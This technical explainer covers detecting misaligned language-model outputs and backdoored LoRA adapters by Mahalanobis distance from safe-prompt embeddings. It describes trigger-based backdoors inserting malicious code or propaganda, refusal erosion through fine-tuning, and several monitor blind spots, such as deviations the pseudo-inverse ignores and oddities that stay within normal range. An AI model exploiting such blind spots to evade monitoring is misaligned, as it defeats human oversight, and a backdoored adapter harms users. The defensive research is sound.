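# Mahalanobis distance from safe prompts as an anomaly detector for language-model outputs and adapters

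## Output embeddings, safe prompts and adapters

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset, scaled by the data's spread in each direction. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, and it has long been used to find outliers. In a language model, the points are vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each response. A detector learns the average and spread of these vectors on prompts known to be safe, then flags any new response that lies too far from the average. It needs no examples of bad behaviour, which helps most when the behaviour is of a kind nobody has seen yet. Researchers have tried the distance on prompts, whole conversations and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves and that anyone can publish.

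### From tokens to one vector

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A response of 200 tokens therefore has 200 hidden states in each layer, or 6,400 in all.

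A distance needs a single vector per response, so somebody has to decide how to pool the hidden states. The usual choice is to average them. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, defined the output embedding as

w = (1/T) (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where gᵢ is the final-layer hidden state for the i-th output token and T is the number of output tokens. Averaging is simple, but it dilutes. If one token in 200 has a very odd hidden state and the rest are ordinary, the average moves by only a two-hundredth of the oddity.

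The alternatives are to take the largest value in each coordinate, or to keep only the last token's hidden state. In most chat models, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's can reflect the whole text. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared the three options in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They added a Mahalanobis distance to the score of a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combination caught on average 44.8% of misaligned conversations using the last token, 40.6% using the maximum and 39.3% using the average. The guard model alone caught 38.8%.

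The last token may not always be best. When the same researchers took hidden states from the model before guard training, the three options performed within a percentage point of each other. Their explanation is that guard training works through the last token, which makes its hidden state unusually informative about safety. A model that only writes responses has not had guard training.

### Three vectors that share a name

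People use "output embedding" for at least three different vectors, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

In its simplest sense, used in the formula above, an output embedding is the average of the adapted model's own hidden states over the tokens it generates. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, but the vector reflects whatever an adapter does to the computation, including changes that barely alter the wording.

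Another approach is to feed the finished text to a second model and use that model's hidden states. Feng and colleagues did this with whole conversations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a similar detector, which averages token vectors from the second-to-last layer of a guard model. Because the second model receives only text, identical conversations get identical vectors whichever adapter was used, so the method can detect an adapter only through its effect on the text. However, it works even when the first model can't be inspected.

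The last candidate is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. It is available before the model generates any text, so a defender could stop a response before it starts. But it cannot reflect whether a response that begins normally goes wrong later. Other vectors computed from the prompt have the same limit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used one activation vector per prompt from a chosen layer, while Salimbeni and colleagues averaged final-layer hidden states over the input tokens.

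"Safe prompts" is also a loose term. A detector learns its mean, spread and threshold from trusted examples, called the calibration set, and researchers choose these examples differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treated ordinary requests for help as normal and tested whether harmful requests stood out. Feng and colleagues used conversations that a judge model had rated as safe. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis baseline takes its mean from safe examples alone but its spread from the full training pool. The choice of examples determines what the detector later treats as anomalous.

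### LoRA adapters and merging

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples, which normally changes all of its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train a small addition beside them. Take a weight matrix W₀ that acts on a hidden state h. With a LoRA adapter attached, the output becomes

y = W₀h + (α/r) B A h.

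The matrix A compresses h into a short vector Ah, the down-projection activation, whose length r is the adapter's rank. The matrix B expands Ah back to full size, and the constant α controls the strength of the addition. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training.

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter usually attaches in many places. Salimbeni and colleagues put theirs on two matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, so every token produced 64 short vectors.

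Whoever deploys an adapter can keep it separate or merge it. Merging means computing

W′ = W₀ + (α/r) B A

once and using W′ from then on. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) gives the reason why this works: the adapter sits in parallel with the original matrix and has no nonlinear step of its own, so the two can simply add up. A merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the same product recovers W₀. Operators who serve many adapters on one base model have a reason not to merge, since with separate adapters they can choose a different one for each request.

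Merging an adapter into the model leaves the outputs and hidden states unchanged apart from rounding, so a detector can use the same output embedding. However, the short vectors Ah are no longer computed separately. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoRAScan* that an adapter's misbehaviour is diluted when defences work on the merged model. Salimbeni and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate in deployment for security reasons, though they concede that hosting platforms do not normally expose the short vectors.

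### Adapters from public hubs

*S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had created hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and image models. Many are free to download from public hubs such as Hugging Face. According to Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users commonly download an adapter, merge it with a base model and deploy the result, often after only a quick check. The base model usually comes from an established organisation, and users can verify that they have the genuine file, but they have to trust the adapter's publisher about who trained it and on what data.

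Such an adapter can do harm in two ways. It may carry a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern known to the attacker, and then produce the output the attacker wanted. Obidov and colleagues give malicious code, political propaganda and covert advertising as examples. Ordinary tests will not reveal a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger. An adapter may also weaken the model's refusals in general, without a trigger. This can happen by accident, and Salimbeni and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can erode safety training. Weakened refusals are easier to find, since a tester can send harmful requests and check whether the model refuses them.

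A defender may therefore want to know whether an adapter is abnormal or whether a particular response is. The answers can differ. A backdoored adapter is already abnormal when someone publishes it, but all its responses may look normal until the trigger appears.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classify whole adapters without running the model. They train a classifier on 20 numbers that summarise an adapter's weights, five statistics for each of four attention matrices. Obidov and colleagues object that the owner of a flagged adapter can do little except discard it, so a false alarm can mean losing a harmless adapter. They check each incoming prompt instead, so a false alarm means one refused request.

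In its basic form, the method uses distance from safe prompts to check single responses. A defender can also use it to check an adapter by running a fixed set of prompts with and without the adapter and comparing the embeddings. Salimbeni and colleagues used a similar method to detect model updates, comparing the embeddings of the same medical questions at different stages of fine-tuning. Checking adapters this way is difficult because a harmless adapter also moves the embeddings, since its purpose is to change the model.

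### How to score a detector

Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source than the calibration data. The data are near OOD if the source is similar and far OOD if it is clearly different. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles, so articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were near OOD and transcripts of casual dialogue were far OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish OOD data from anomalies, which are points unlike most others but can come from the same source. A safe but eccentric response is an anomaly without being OOD.

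Suppose a detector has given these distances to fourteen responses:

| Responses | Distances |
|---|---|
| Ten safe | 50, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58, 60, 61, 63, 70 |
| Four bad | 54, 62, 68, 75 |

With the threshold at 65, the detector flags one safe response out of ten, a false positive rate of 10%, and two of the four bad ones, a recall of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 61.5 raises recall to 75% but doubles the false positive rate to 20%.

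AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random safe one, so it measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. The four bad and ten safe responses here form 40 pairs. The bad response at 54 scores higher than three safe ones, the one at 62 higher than eight, the one at 68 higher than nine and the one at 75 higher than all ten. The bad response therefore scores higher in 30 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that bad cases tend to score as more normal than safe ones.

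Near-OOD text is usually harder to detect than far-OOD text. Using input embeddings, Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.995 on one set of dialogues but only 0.651 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Output embeddings raised the AUROC on those articles to 0.944. These figures measure how well a detector distinguishes texts by source, so a detector can score well without being able to tell safe text from unsafe text.

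A false positive rate also depends on the safe cases used to measure it. Feng and colleagues set theirs at 1% on safe conversations from the same source as the calibration data. That rate may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of safe conversations, and their detector flagged nearly all of a set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

### Three views of the distance

One view is that the distance is a useful general alarm, because it measures departure from known good behaviour and so doesn't require anyone to list the possible harms. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this case. A second view, for which Li and colleagues supply much of the argument, is that the distance measures novelty in a model's features, and that novelty is a poor proxy for danger. A third is that a defender with a suspect adapter should examine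 the adapter itself, either its weights or the short vectors Ah, as Obidov and colleagues do. Much of the disagreement depends on whether an adapter's misbehaviour shows in the output embedding at all. If it does, one alarm could cover many adapters and kinds of harm, but if the embedding stays within its normal range, no threshold will separate the bad responses from the safe ones.

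## Computing the distance from a calibration set

The detector estimates a mean and a covariance matrix from its safe examples. The covariance matrix is a square table that records how much each coordinate of the embedding varies and which coordinates vary together. A few hundred examples usually give a decent estimate of the mean. The covariance matrix is much harder to estimate because it has more than eight million distinct entries for embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and this difficulty causes most of the method's practical problems.

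### The procedure

1. Collect n prompts that somebody trusts to be safe.
2. Generate a response to each prompt with a trusted model, for example the base model without any adapter.
3. Pool the hidden states of each response into an output embedding. This gives n vectors w₁, …, wₙ of d numbers each.
4. Compute the mean μ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n and the covariance matrix S = [(w₁ − μ)(w₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (wₙ − μ)(wₙ − μ)ᵀ]/(n − 1).
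5. Invert S.
6. For a new response with embedding w, compute the squared distance and flag the response if it exceeds a threshold.

The formula in step 6 is

D²(w) = (w − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of this number. Most researchers skip the root, because it does not change which responses score highest.

If a defender generated the calibration responses with the suspect adapter itself, the adapter's behavior would become part of what counts as normal. Computing time is rarely an obstacle, because steps 1 to 5 run once and step 6 takes a single pass through the inverted matrix. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports that, on translation models, preparation took 40 seconds and each new text took 3 milliseconds.

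### What the formula does

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the eigenvectors of S. These are d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d along which the calibration data vary without correlation, and each has an eigenvalue λⱼ, which is the variance along that direction. If cⱼ is the deviation of w from the mean along vⱼ, then

D²(w) = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_d²/λ_d.

The calculation divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. A small deviation in a direction where safe responses hardly differ can therefore add more to the distance than a large one in a direction where they differ widely.

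Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them were 0.8. One eigenvector points along (1, 1), where both coordinates rise together, and has variance 1.8. The other points along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, and has variance 0.2. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie at an ordinary squared distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

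- for (1, 1): 2/1.8 = 1.11
- for (1, −1): 2/0.2 = 10.

Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual taken alone. The combination is unusual, and checking the coordinates one at a time would miss it.

Suppose the calibration embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *How is BERT surprised?* that the negative logarithm of the probability density at w is then D²(w)/2 plus a constant. Flagging large distances therefore means flagging responses that the fitted Gaussian makes improbable. In the example, the density at (1, 1) is about 85 times the density at (1, −1).

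With the true mean and covariance, each of the d terms in the eigenvector form averages 1 over safe responses, so an ordinary safe response with 4,096 dimensions scores around 4,096 rather than zero. The score is most sensitive to errors in the small eigenvalues. If the estimate for the second direction above were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the score of (1, −1) would double to 20, while an error of the same size in the first eigenvalue would barely change the score of (1, 1).

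### From skulls to classifiers to text

Mahalanobis wanted to compare skulls by their measurements. A skull that is large in one measurement tends to be large in the others, so Euclidean distance would count overall size several times.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied the distance to neural networks that classify images. A standard classifier computes class probabilities from its last layer's features. These probabilities have the same form as those from a model in which each class's features follow a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. A trained classifier's features might therefore roughly fit such a model. Lee et al. computed a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. Assigning each image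 to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original network, which supports the Gaussian assumption.

The detection results depended heavily on additions to the basic method. In one test, the network was trained on photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifier's own confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers, the distance alone detected 54.5%, and a rival method called ODIN detected 86.6%. The distance detected 92.3% when Lee and colleagues altered each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class mean, 91.5% when they instead combined distances from all the network's layers, and 96.4% when they did both. They chose the layer weights with a small classifier trained on validation samples, though they report that tuning on familiar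 images alone worked about as well. A text detector can also combine layers, but the image alteration has no simple counterpart for text, which consists of discrete tokens. For a detector that uses only the last layer, the 54.5% is perhaps the fairest guide.

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the distance to text. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, the distance outperformed scores based on a classifier's output probabilities and on likelihood ratios.

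Li, Zhu and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to study how language models process odd sentences. They fitted a Gaussian to the token vectors in each layer of three models, using ordinary English sentences, and then compared 67,000 pairs of sentences in which only one was acceptable. With the best model, RoBERTa, the unacceptable sentence scored as more anomalous in 83% of pairs. The best layer was the ninth of twelve in one model, the eleventh in another and the sixth in the third. Accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer of all three, probably because that layer is specialised for predicting missing words. Output embeddings usually come from the last layer, so a defender has reason to try earlier layers too.

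The results also varied with the kind of oddity. Grammatical errors moved the hidden states well outside the normal range, but violations of common sense did not in any layer. For pairs such as "Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime" and the same sentence with "sheriffs" in place of "defendants", the distance picked out the odd sentence 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet RoBERTa gave the sensible word the higher probability in 93.9% of the same pairs. A model's predictions can therefore reflect an oddity that a single Gaussian fitted to its hidden states does not detect, and an adapter's misbehaviour might be an oddity of this kind.

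### Fewer prompts than dimensions

Step 5 of the procedure assumes that S has an inverse, but often it doesn't. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) note in *Igeood* that the covariance matrix in Lee and colleagues' method frequently lacks full rank. The usual response is to substitute a pseudo-inverse. The problem can be severe with language models, because embeddings have many dimensions and a hand-checked set of safe prompts may be small.

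With 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the 500 deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 499, and they span at most 499 dimensions. S therefore has at most 499 positive eigenvalues and at least 3,597 that equal zero. The eigenvector formula would divide by zero in the terms for those zero eigenvalues. The pseudo-inverse, S⁺, drops those terms. The program then runs and produces plausible distances, but they have two serious defects.

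The first defect is that every calibration point gets the same distance. For example, if two points on a line have values 3 and 7, the mean is 5, both deviations have size 2 and the variance is (4 + 4)/1 = 8, so each squared distance is 4/8 = 0.5. Any two different values give the same result.

For the general case, put the deviations w₁ − μ, …, wₙ − μ into the rows of a matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The squared distances of the calibration points are the diagonal entries of

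X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) P,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column has n entries that sum to zero, because the deviations do. If there are at least n − 1 dimensions and no embedding is redundant, the columns span every vector whose entries sum to zero. Projecting onto that space means subtracting the average from each entry, so each diagonal entry of P is 1 − 1/n. Every calibration point therefore has

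D² = (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n,

which for n = 500 is 249,001/500, or 498.0.

The result does not depend on the embeddings. The most unusual response in the calibration set and the most typical one both score 498, so a defender cannot use these distances to choose a threshold and needs held-out safe responses instead.

The other defect concerns new responses. Split the deviation of a new embedding into two parts, w − μ = a + b, where a lies in the span of the calibration deviations and b is perpendicular to it. Every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue lies in that span, so b has no component along any of them and S⁺b = 0. The squared distance reduces to

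D²(w) = aᵀ S⁺ a.

b contributes nothing to the score, however large it is. A response with a = 0 and an enormous b would score zero, lower than any of the 500 safe examples. If an adapter shifted the embeddings in a random direction, on average about 88% of the squared shift would fall in the 3,597 of 4,096 dimensions that the formula drops. Safe responses never varied in these dimensions, so a deviation there ought to be the most suspicious.

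With only slightly more prompts than dimensions, S is invertible but its inverse is inaccurate. The smallest eigenvalues come out too small, and dividing by them inflates the scores of new responses. For Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 prompts, the calibration points have an average squared distance of about 4,095, while new safe responses from the same source average about 22,700. With 50,000 prompts, the average for new responses falls to about 4,460. Ren and colleagues used 100,000 examples for their translation model's 512-dimensional embeddings, which is plenty by this standard. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 sentences, but each sentence supplied about 15 token vectors, giving roughly 20 vectors per dimension in total. Pooling produces one vector per response, so matching that ratio at 4,096 dimensions would take about 80,000 responses.

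### Remedies for a poor covariance estimate

The simplest remedy is a ridge, which replaces S with S + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. This adds ε to every eigenvalue, so none is zero, and the perpendicular part b contributes its squared length divided by ε. But ε is hard to choose. A very small ε gives b almost unlimited weight, whereas the pseudo-inverse gives it none. Nearly all new responses, including safe ones, would then look extreme, because almost any response has some component outside the span of 500 examples. A very large ε ranks responses in the same order as ordinary distance.

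Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage sets the amount automatically. It replaces S with

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI,

where m is the average variance across all dimensions and ρ lies between 0 and 1. A formula estimates from the calibration data which ρ brings the result closest, in expected squared error, to the true covariance matrix. This avoids tuning by hand, but the most accurate covariance matrix need not give the best detector. With 500 prompts, shrinkage also assigns the same variance to all 3,597 directions about which the data are silent.

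Another option is to keep only the top principal components, the directions with the largest eigenvalues. A few hundred prompts may be enough to estimate the top 50 variances reasonably well, and the formula then has 50 terms. But the distance no longer detects anomalies in the discarded directions. A defender can reduce this problem by separately scoring the length of the part of the vector that lies in those directions.

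A diagonal covariance matrix keeps each coordinate's variance and sets all correlations to zero. It needs only 4,096 estimates, so 500 prompts suffice. The price is the loss of exactly the information that separated (1, −1) from (1, 1). The two points from the earlier example show what each remedy does:

| Method | Squared distance of (1, 1) | Squared distance of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 1.11 | 10 |
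| Ridge, ε = 0.2 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Shrinkage, ρ = 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| First principal component only | 1.11 | 0 |
| Diagonal covariance | 2 | 2 |

The ridge and shrinkage keep the right order but reduce the contrast, while the principal component reverses the order. In experiments by Li, Zhu and colleagues, a full covariance matrix picked out the unacceptable sentence in 83.0% of pairs, a diagonal one in 75.5% and a single variance for all coordinates in 75.2%. Most of the advantage over ordinary distance therefore came from the correlations. This favors using shrinkage rather than a diagonal matrix when data are scarce, and generating more calibration responses where possible, since prompts take little effort compared with the rest of the work.

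Feature normalisation addresses a different fault. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the distance detects unfamiliar images well with some image classifiers but badly with others that are just as accurate. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length, but the feature vectors of the poorly performing networks varied in length far more than the fitted Gaussians implied. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Single-colour images often passed as normal because they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

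Müller and Hein propose dividing every vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, and doing the same to each new vector. They tested this on 44 classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and 41 of the 44 networks improved. Two of the three exceptions already had vectors of fairly even length. Three of the networks had failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 sets of synthetic noise images, and after normalisation they failed on none.

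All this evidence comes from images. Text has a further complication, because output embeddings are averages over tokens and short responses have fewer tokens to average. If hidden states varied independently from token to token, the variance of the average would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so the embedding of a 10-token refusal would have 20 times the variance of that of a 200-token answer. Real hidden states are correlated, so the effect should be smaller, but a calibration set of long answers may still make short ones look anomalous. Normalising the vectors would not fully fix this, since the direction of a short average is also noisier. A more direct precaution is to include responses of every usual length in the calibration set.

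### Input scores, output scores and the relative distance

Ren and colleagues gave the method its standard form for text generation. They used a summarisation model and an English-French translation model, each with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. In addition to the output embedding, they computed an input embedding by averaging the encoder's final-layer hidden states. They fitted one Gaussian to the input embeddings and another to the output embeddings, so each new case receives an input score and an output score.

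The output Gaussian was fitted to the reference outputs in the training data, such as the published summaries of BBC articles, but the model wrote the outputs scored at test time. Part of each output score may therefore reflect how the model's writing differs from the reference summaries, even on familiar articles. Calibrating on the model's own responses to safe prompts avoids this.

Their main addition was the relative Mahalanobis distance. Ren had introduced it for classifiers in 2021, with a partly different team, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The version for text generators fits a second, background Gaussian to a broad collection of text and subtracts one squared distance from the other:

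relative distance = D²(w; calibration) − D²(w; background).

A positive score means that, apart from a constant, the text fits the background data better than it fits the calibration data. The subtraction cancels oddities that add equally to both distances. Suppose one response has squared distances of 5,000 from the calibration data and 5,100 from the background, and another has 4,600 and 4,300. The plain distance ranks the first as more anomalous, but the relative scores are −100 and 300, which reverses the ranking.

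For the background, Ren and colleagues used documents from C4, a large crawl of English web pages, for summarisation, and a similar crawl of English-French sentence pairs for translation. They ran their own model on these inputs and fitted the output background to what it produced. They chose these decoded outputs because no one has to supply reference summaries for web pages, and because a model working on unfamiliar material tends to produce faulty text, which sharpens the contrast with the good reference outputs. For example, when given CNN articles, the summarisation model sometimes produced only the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

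The relative distance is closely related to an ordinary trained classifier. If both Gaussians had the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in w would cancel and leave

2(μ_background − μ_calibration)ᵀ S⁻¹ w + constant,

a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. This is the form of score that logistic regression learns from labelled examples of the two groups. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier too, to separate calibration embeddings from background ones. They also tested perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's output is by the model's own token probabilities. The AUROCs for telling BBC articles from five other sources were as follows.

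| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news outlets | Reddit stories | Forum conversations | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
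| Output, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |

Subtracting the background distance helped most on the input embeddings of other news articles, where the plain distance was weakest. The plain distance already did well on output embeddings and improved less there. Logistic regression was even better at separating near-OOD news, but it gave news articles and dialogues similar scores, whereas the relative distance placed the other news sources between the BBC and the dialogues. That ordering is useful to a defender who wants to know how far a response is from the calibration set.

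In translation, input scores generally worked better than output scores. Ren and colleagues suggest that output scores are more sensitive in summarisation because summaries of unfamiliar material go wrong in obvious ways, through repetition or irrelevance. Using the relative distance raised the input AUROC from 0.668 to 0.943 for Reddit comments and from 0.737 to 0.957 for passages from the Koran.

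Subtracting the background distance made detection worse for legal texts. The plain distance was close to chance, at 0.511 for inputs and 0.482 for outputs, and the relative distance fell to 0.389 and 0.355. Legal texts scored as more normal than the translator's own test data, probably because they shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them better than any other set, so an alarm would have been of little use. The distance can completely miss a change of source when the wording stays familiar, and subtracting the distance to a background that the text resembles even less can make the change harder to detect.

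Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the quality of an output. Human raters judged 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources. Across all four, the relative output distance had a rank correlation of 0.385 with the ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.300 for perplexity and 0.415 for the two combined. Among BBC articles alone, the correlation for the relative output distance was only 0.053. The distance mostly identified sources on which the model performs badly and provided almost no information about which summaries of familiar articles were bad. A safety detector faces a similar task when a harmful response concerns an everyday subject.

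It is uncertain how much of this carries over to chat models. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models, which include most chat models, but did not test any. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a variant of the relative distance on a chat model's prompts in the same year.

### One Gaussian for many kinds of response

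So far, we have assumed that safe responses form a single cluster around one mean. But a calibration set may include recipes, Python code and condolence letters, and their mean may not resemble any of them.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose half the calibration points cluster around −10 and half around 10, with a variance of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. A new point at 0 gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, although it is 10 within-cluster standard deviations from the center of either cluster. A new point at 20 is just as far from its nearest cluster, but its distance is only about 2 because the gap between the clusters inflates the overall variance.

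The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form a single cluster, which Darrin and colleagues call its main drawback. They found signs that this assumption fails in translation models. When they projected the encoder's hidden features onto two principal components, they saw several separate clusters in both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. For image and text classifiers, the assumption can be avoided by computing a separate mean for each class, as Lee and colleagues did, but text generators have no classes.

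The consequences in their tests were fairly mild. *RAINPROOF* proposes scores that use only the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens, and compares them with the Mahalanobis distance on three kinds of change:

| Change in the data | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best *RAINPROOF* score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| A different language | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A different subject area | 0.78 | 0.86 |
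| A different kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 |

In a test with BLOOMZ, a larger model trained to follow instructions, the distance scored 0.66 and the best alternative 0.71. The distance therefore scored below the best alternative in every test but remained competitive, except perhaps on subject areas. The clusters appeared in the encoder's features, which describe the input. Output embeddings may cluster in the same way, and probably do for a general-purpose assistant, but these plots do not establish it.

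Li, Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that a single Gaussian is a sensible default when the true shape of the distribution is unknown, because it makes the fewest additional assumptions of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. They also tried fitting mixtures of several Gaussians. Accuracy rose from 83.0% with one Gaussian to 84.9% with eight, then fell to 82.7% with sixteen, and they judged the gain too small to justify the extra training time. However, their data were token vectors from general English prose, and responses to very different tasks may separate more clearly into clusters.

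Ren and colleagues tested the distance to the thousandth-nearest calibration example, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. On the input embeddings of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it scored 0.887 against 0.651 for the plain Mahalanobis distance, but on output embeddings it did worse for all five sources. Dropping the Gaussian assumption therefore doesn't always improve detection.

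A defender who knows the subject of each calibration prompt can compute a mean for each subject and score a response by its distance to the nearest mean. Giving each subject its own covariance matrix as well brings back the shortage of data. If 5,000 responses are divided evenly among ten subjects, each subject has 500, and with 4,096 dimensions every calibration point would again score 498. The defender can keep the separate means without splitting the data by pooling the deviations from all ten means into one shared covariance matrix, as Lee and colleagues did for image classes.

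## Choosing the threshold

A defender has to decide how large a distance should raise an alarm. They usually choose an acceptable false positive rate, often 1%, and look for the threshold that produces it. They can derive the threshold from theory with the chi-square rule or take it from the scores of held-out safe responses with the quantile rule. A defender with only a few dozen safe responses can extrapolate from their median score.

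### The chi-square rule

If safe embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, D² is a sum of d independent squared standard normal variables. This sum has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom (*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality*, 2019), so its mean is d and its variance is 2d. With 4,096 dimensions, D² for safe responses averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90.5, and 99% of safe responses score below about 4,310. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this distribution to flag unusual situations for reinforcement-learning agents.

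The rule is convenient because it needs no scores from safe responses, but small errors in its assumptions have large effects. The standard deviation of the score is only 2.2% of its mean, and a response that lies 2.6% farther than typical from the safe prompts' mean in every direction reaches the threshold of 4,310.

One such error comes from treating the estimated covariance matrix as if it were the true one. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) gives the exact distribution for Gaussian data. When n calibration points supply both the mean and the covariance, the squared distance of a new point is distributed as

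D² ~ [d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d))] F,

where F follows an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. The average is close to dn/(n − d − 2), which exceeds d by a wide margin unless n is much larger than d. With 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 4,310, the chi-square rule would perform as follows:

| Calibration responses | Average D² of new safe responses | Share of them flagged |
|---|---|---|
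| 20,000 | 5,150 | practically all |
| 50,000 | 4,460 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 4,270 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,113 | 1.6% |

A defender can correct this by using the F distribution directly, which puts the 1% threshold near 5,450 for 20,000 responses. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds each new text to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance, rescales the distance to lie between 0 and 1, and compares it with a critical value from a Beta distribution.

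Both corrections still assume Gaussian data, and real embeddings often aren't Gaussian. In image classifiers where the distance worked badly, Müller and Hein also found far more extreme values along single directions than a Gaussian would produce. Darrin and colleagues saw separate clusters in translation models, which don't fit a Gaussian either. Feng and colleagues describe unsquared distances of 50 to 100 as typical, but Gaussian data in thousands of dimensions would give unsquared distances with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Unfamiliar conversations may explain some of that range, but it seems far too wide for the chi-square rule to be reliable.

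The theoretical value, dn/(n − d − 2), is still useful as a check. If the squared distances of held-out safe responses average far more than this, either the embeddings are not Gaussian or the held-out responses differ from the calibration set, and the defender should find out which.

### Quantiles of held-out responses

A safer rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The defender fits the mean and covariance on one set of safe responses, scores a separate set, and sets the threshold so that about 1% of those scores exceed it. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) uses this rule to catch backdoor triggers in image classifiers, fitting on 2,000 clean images and setting the threshold on other clean images.

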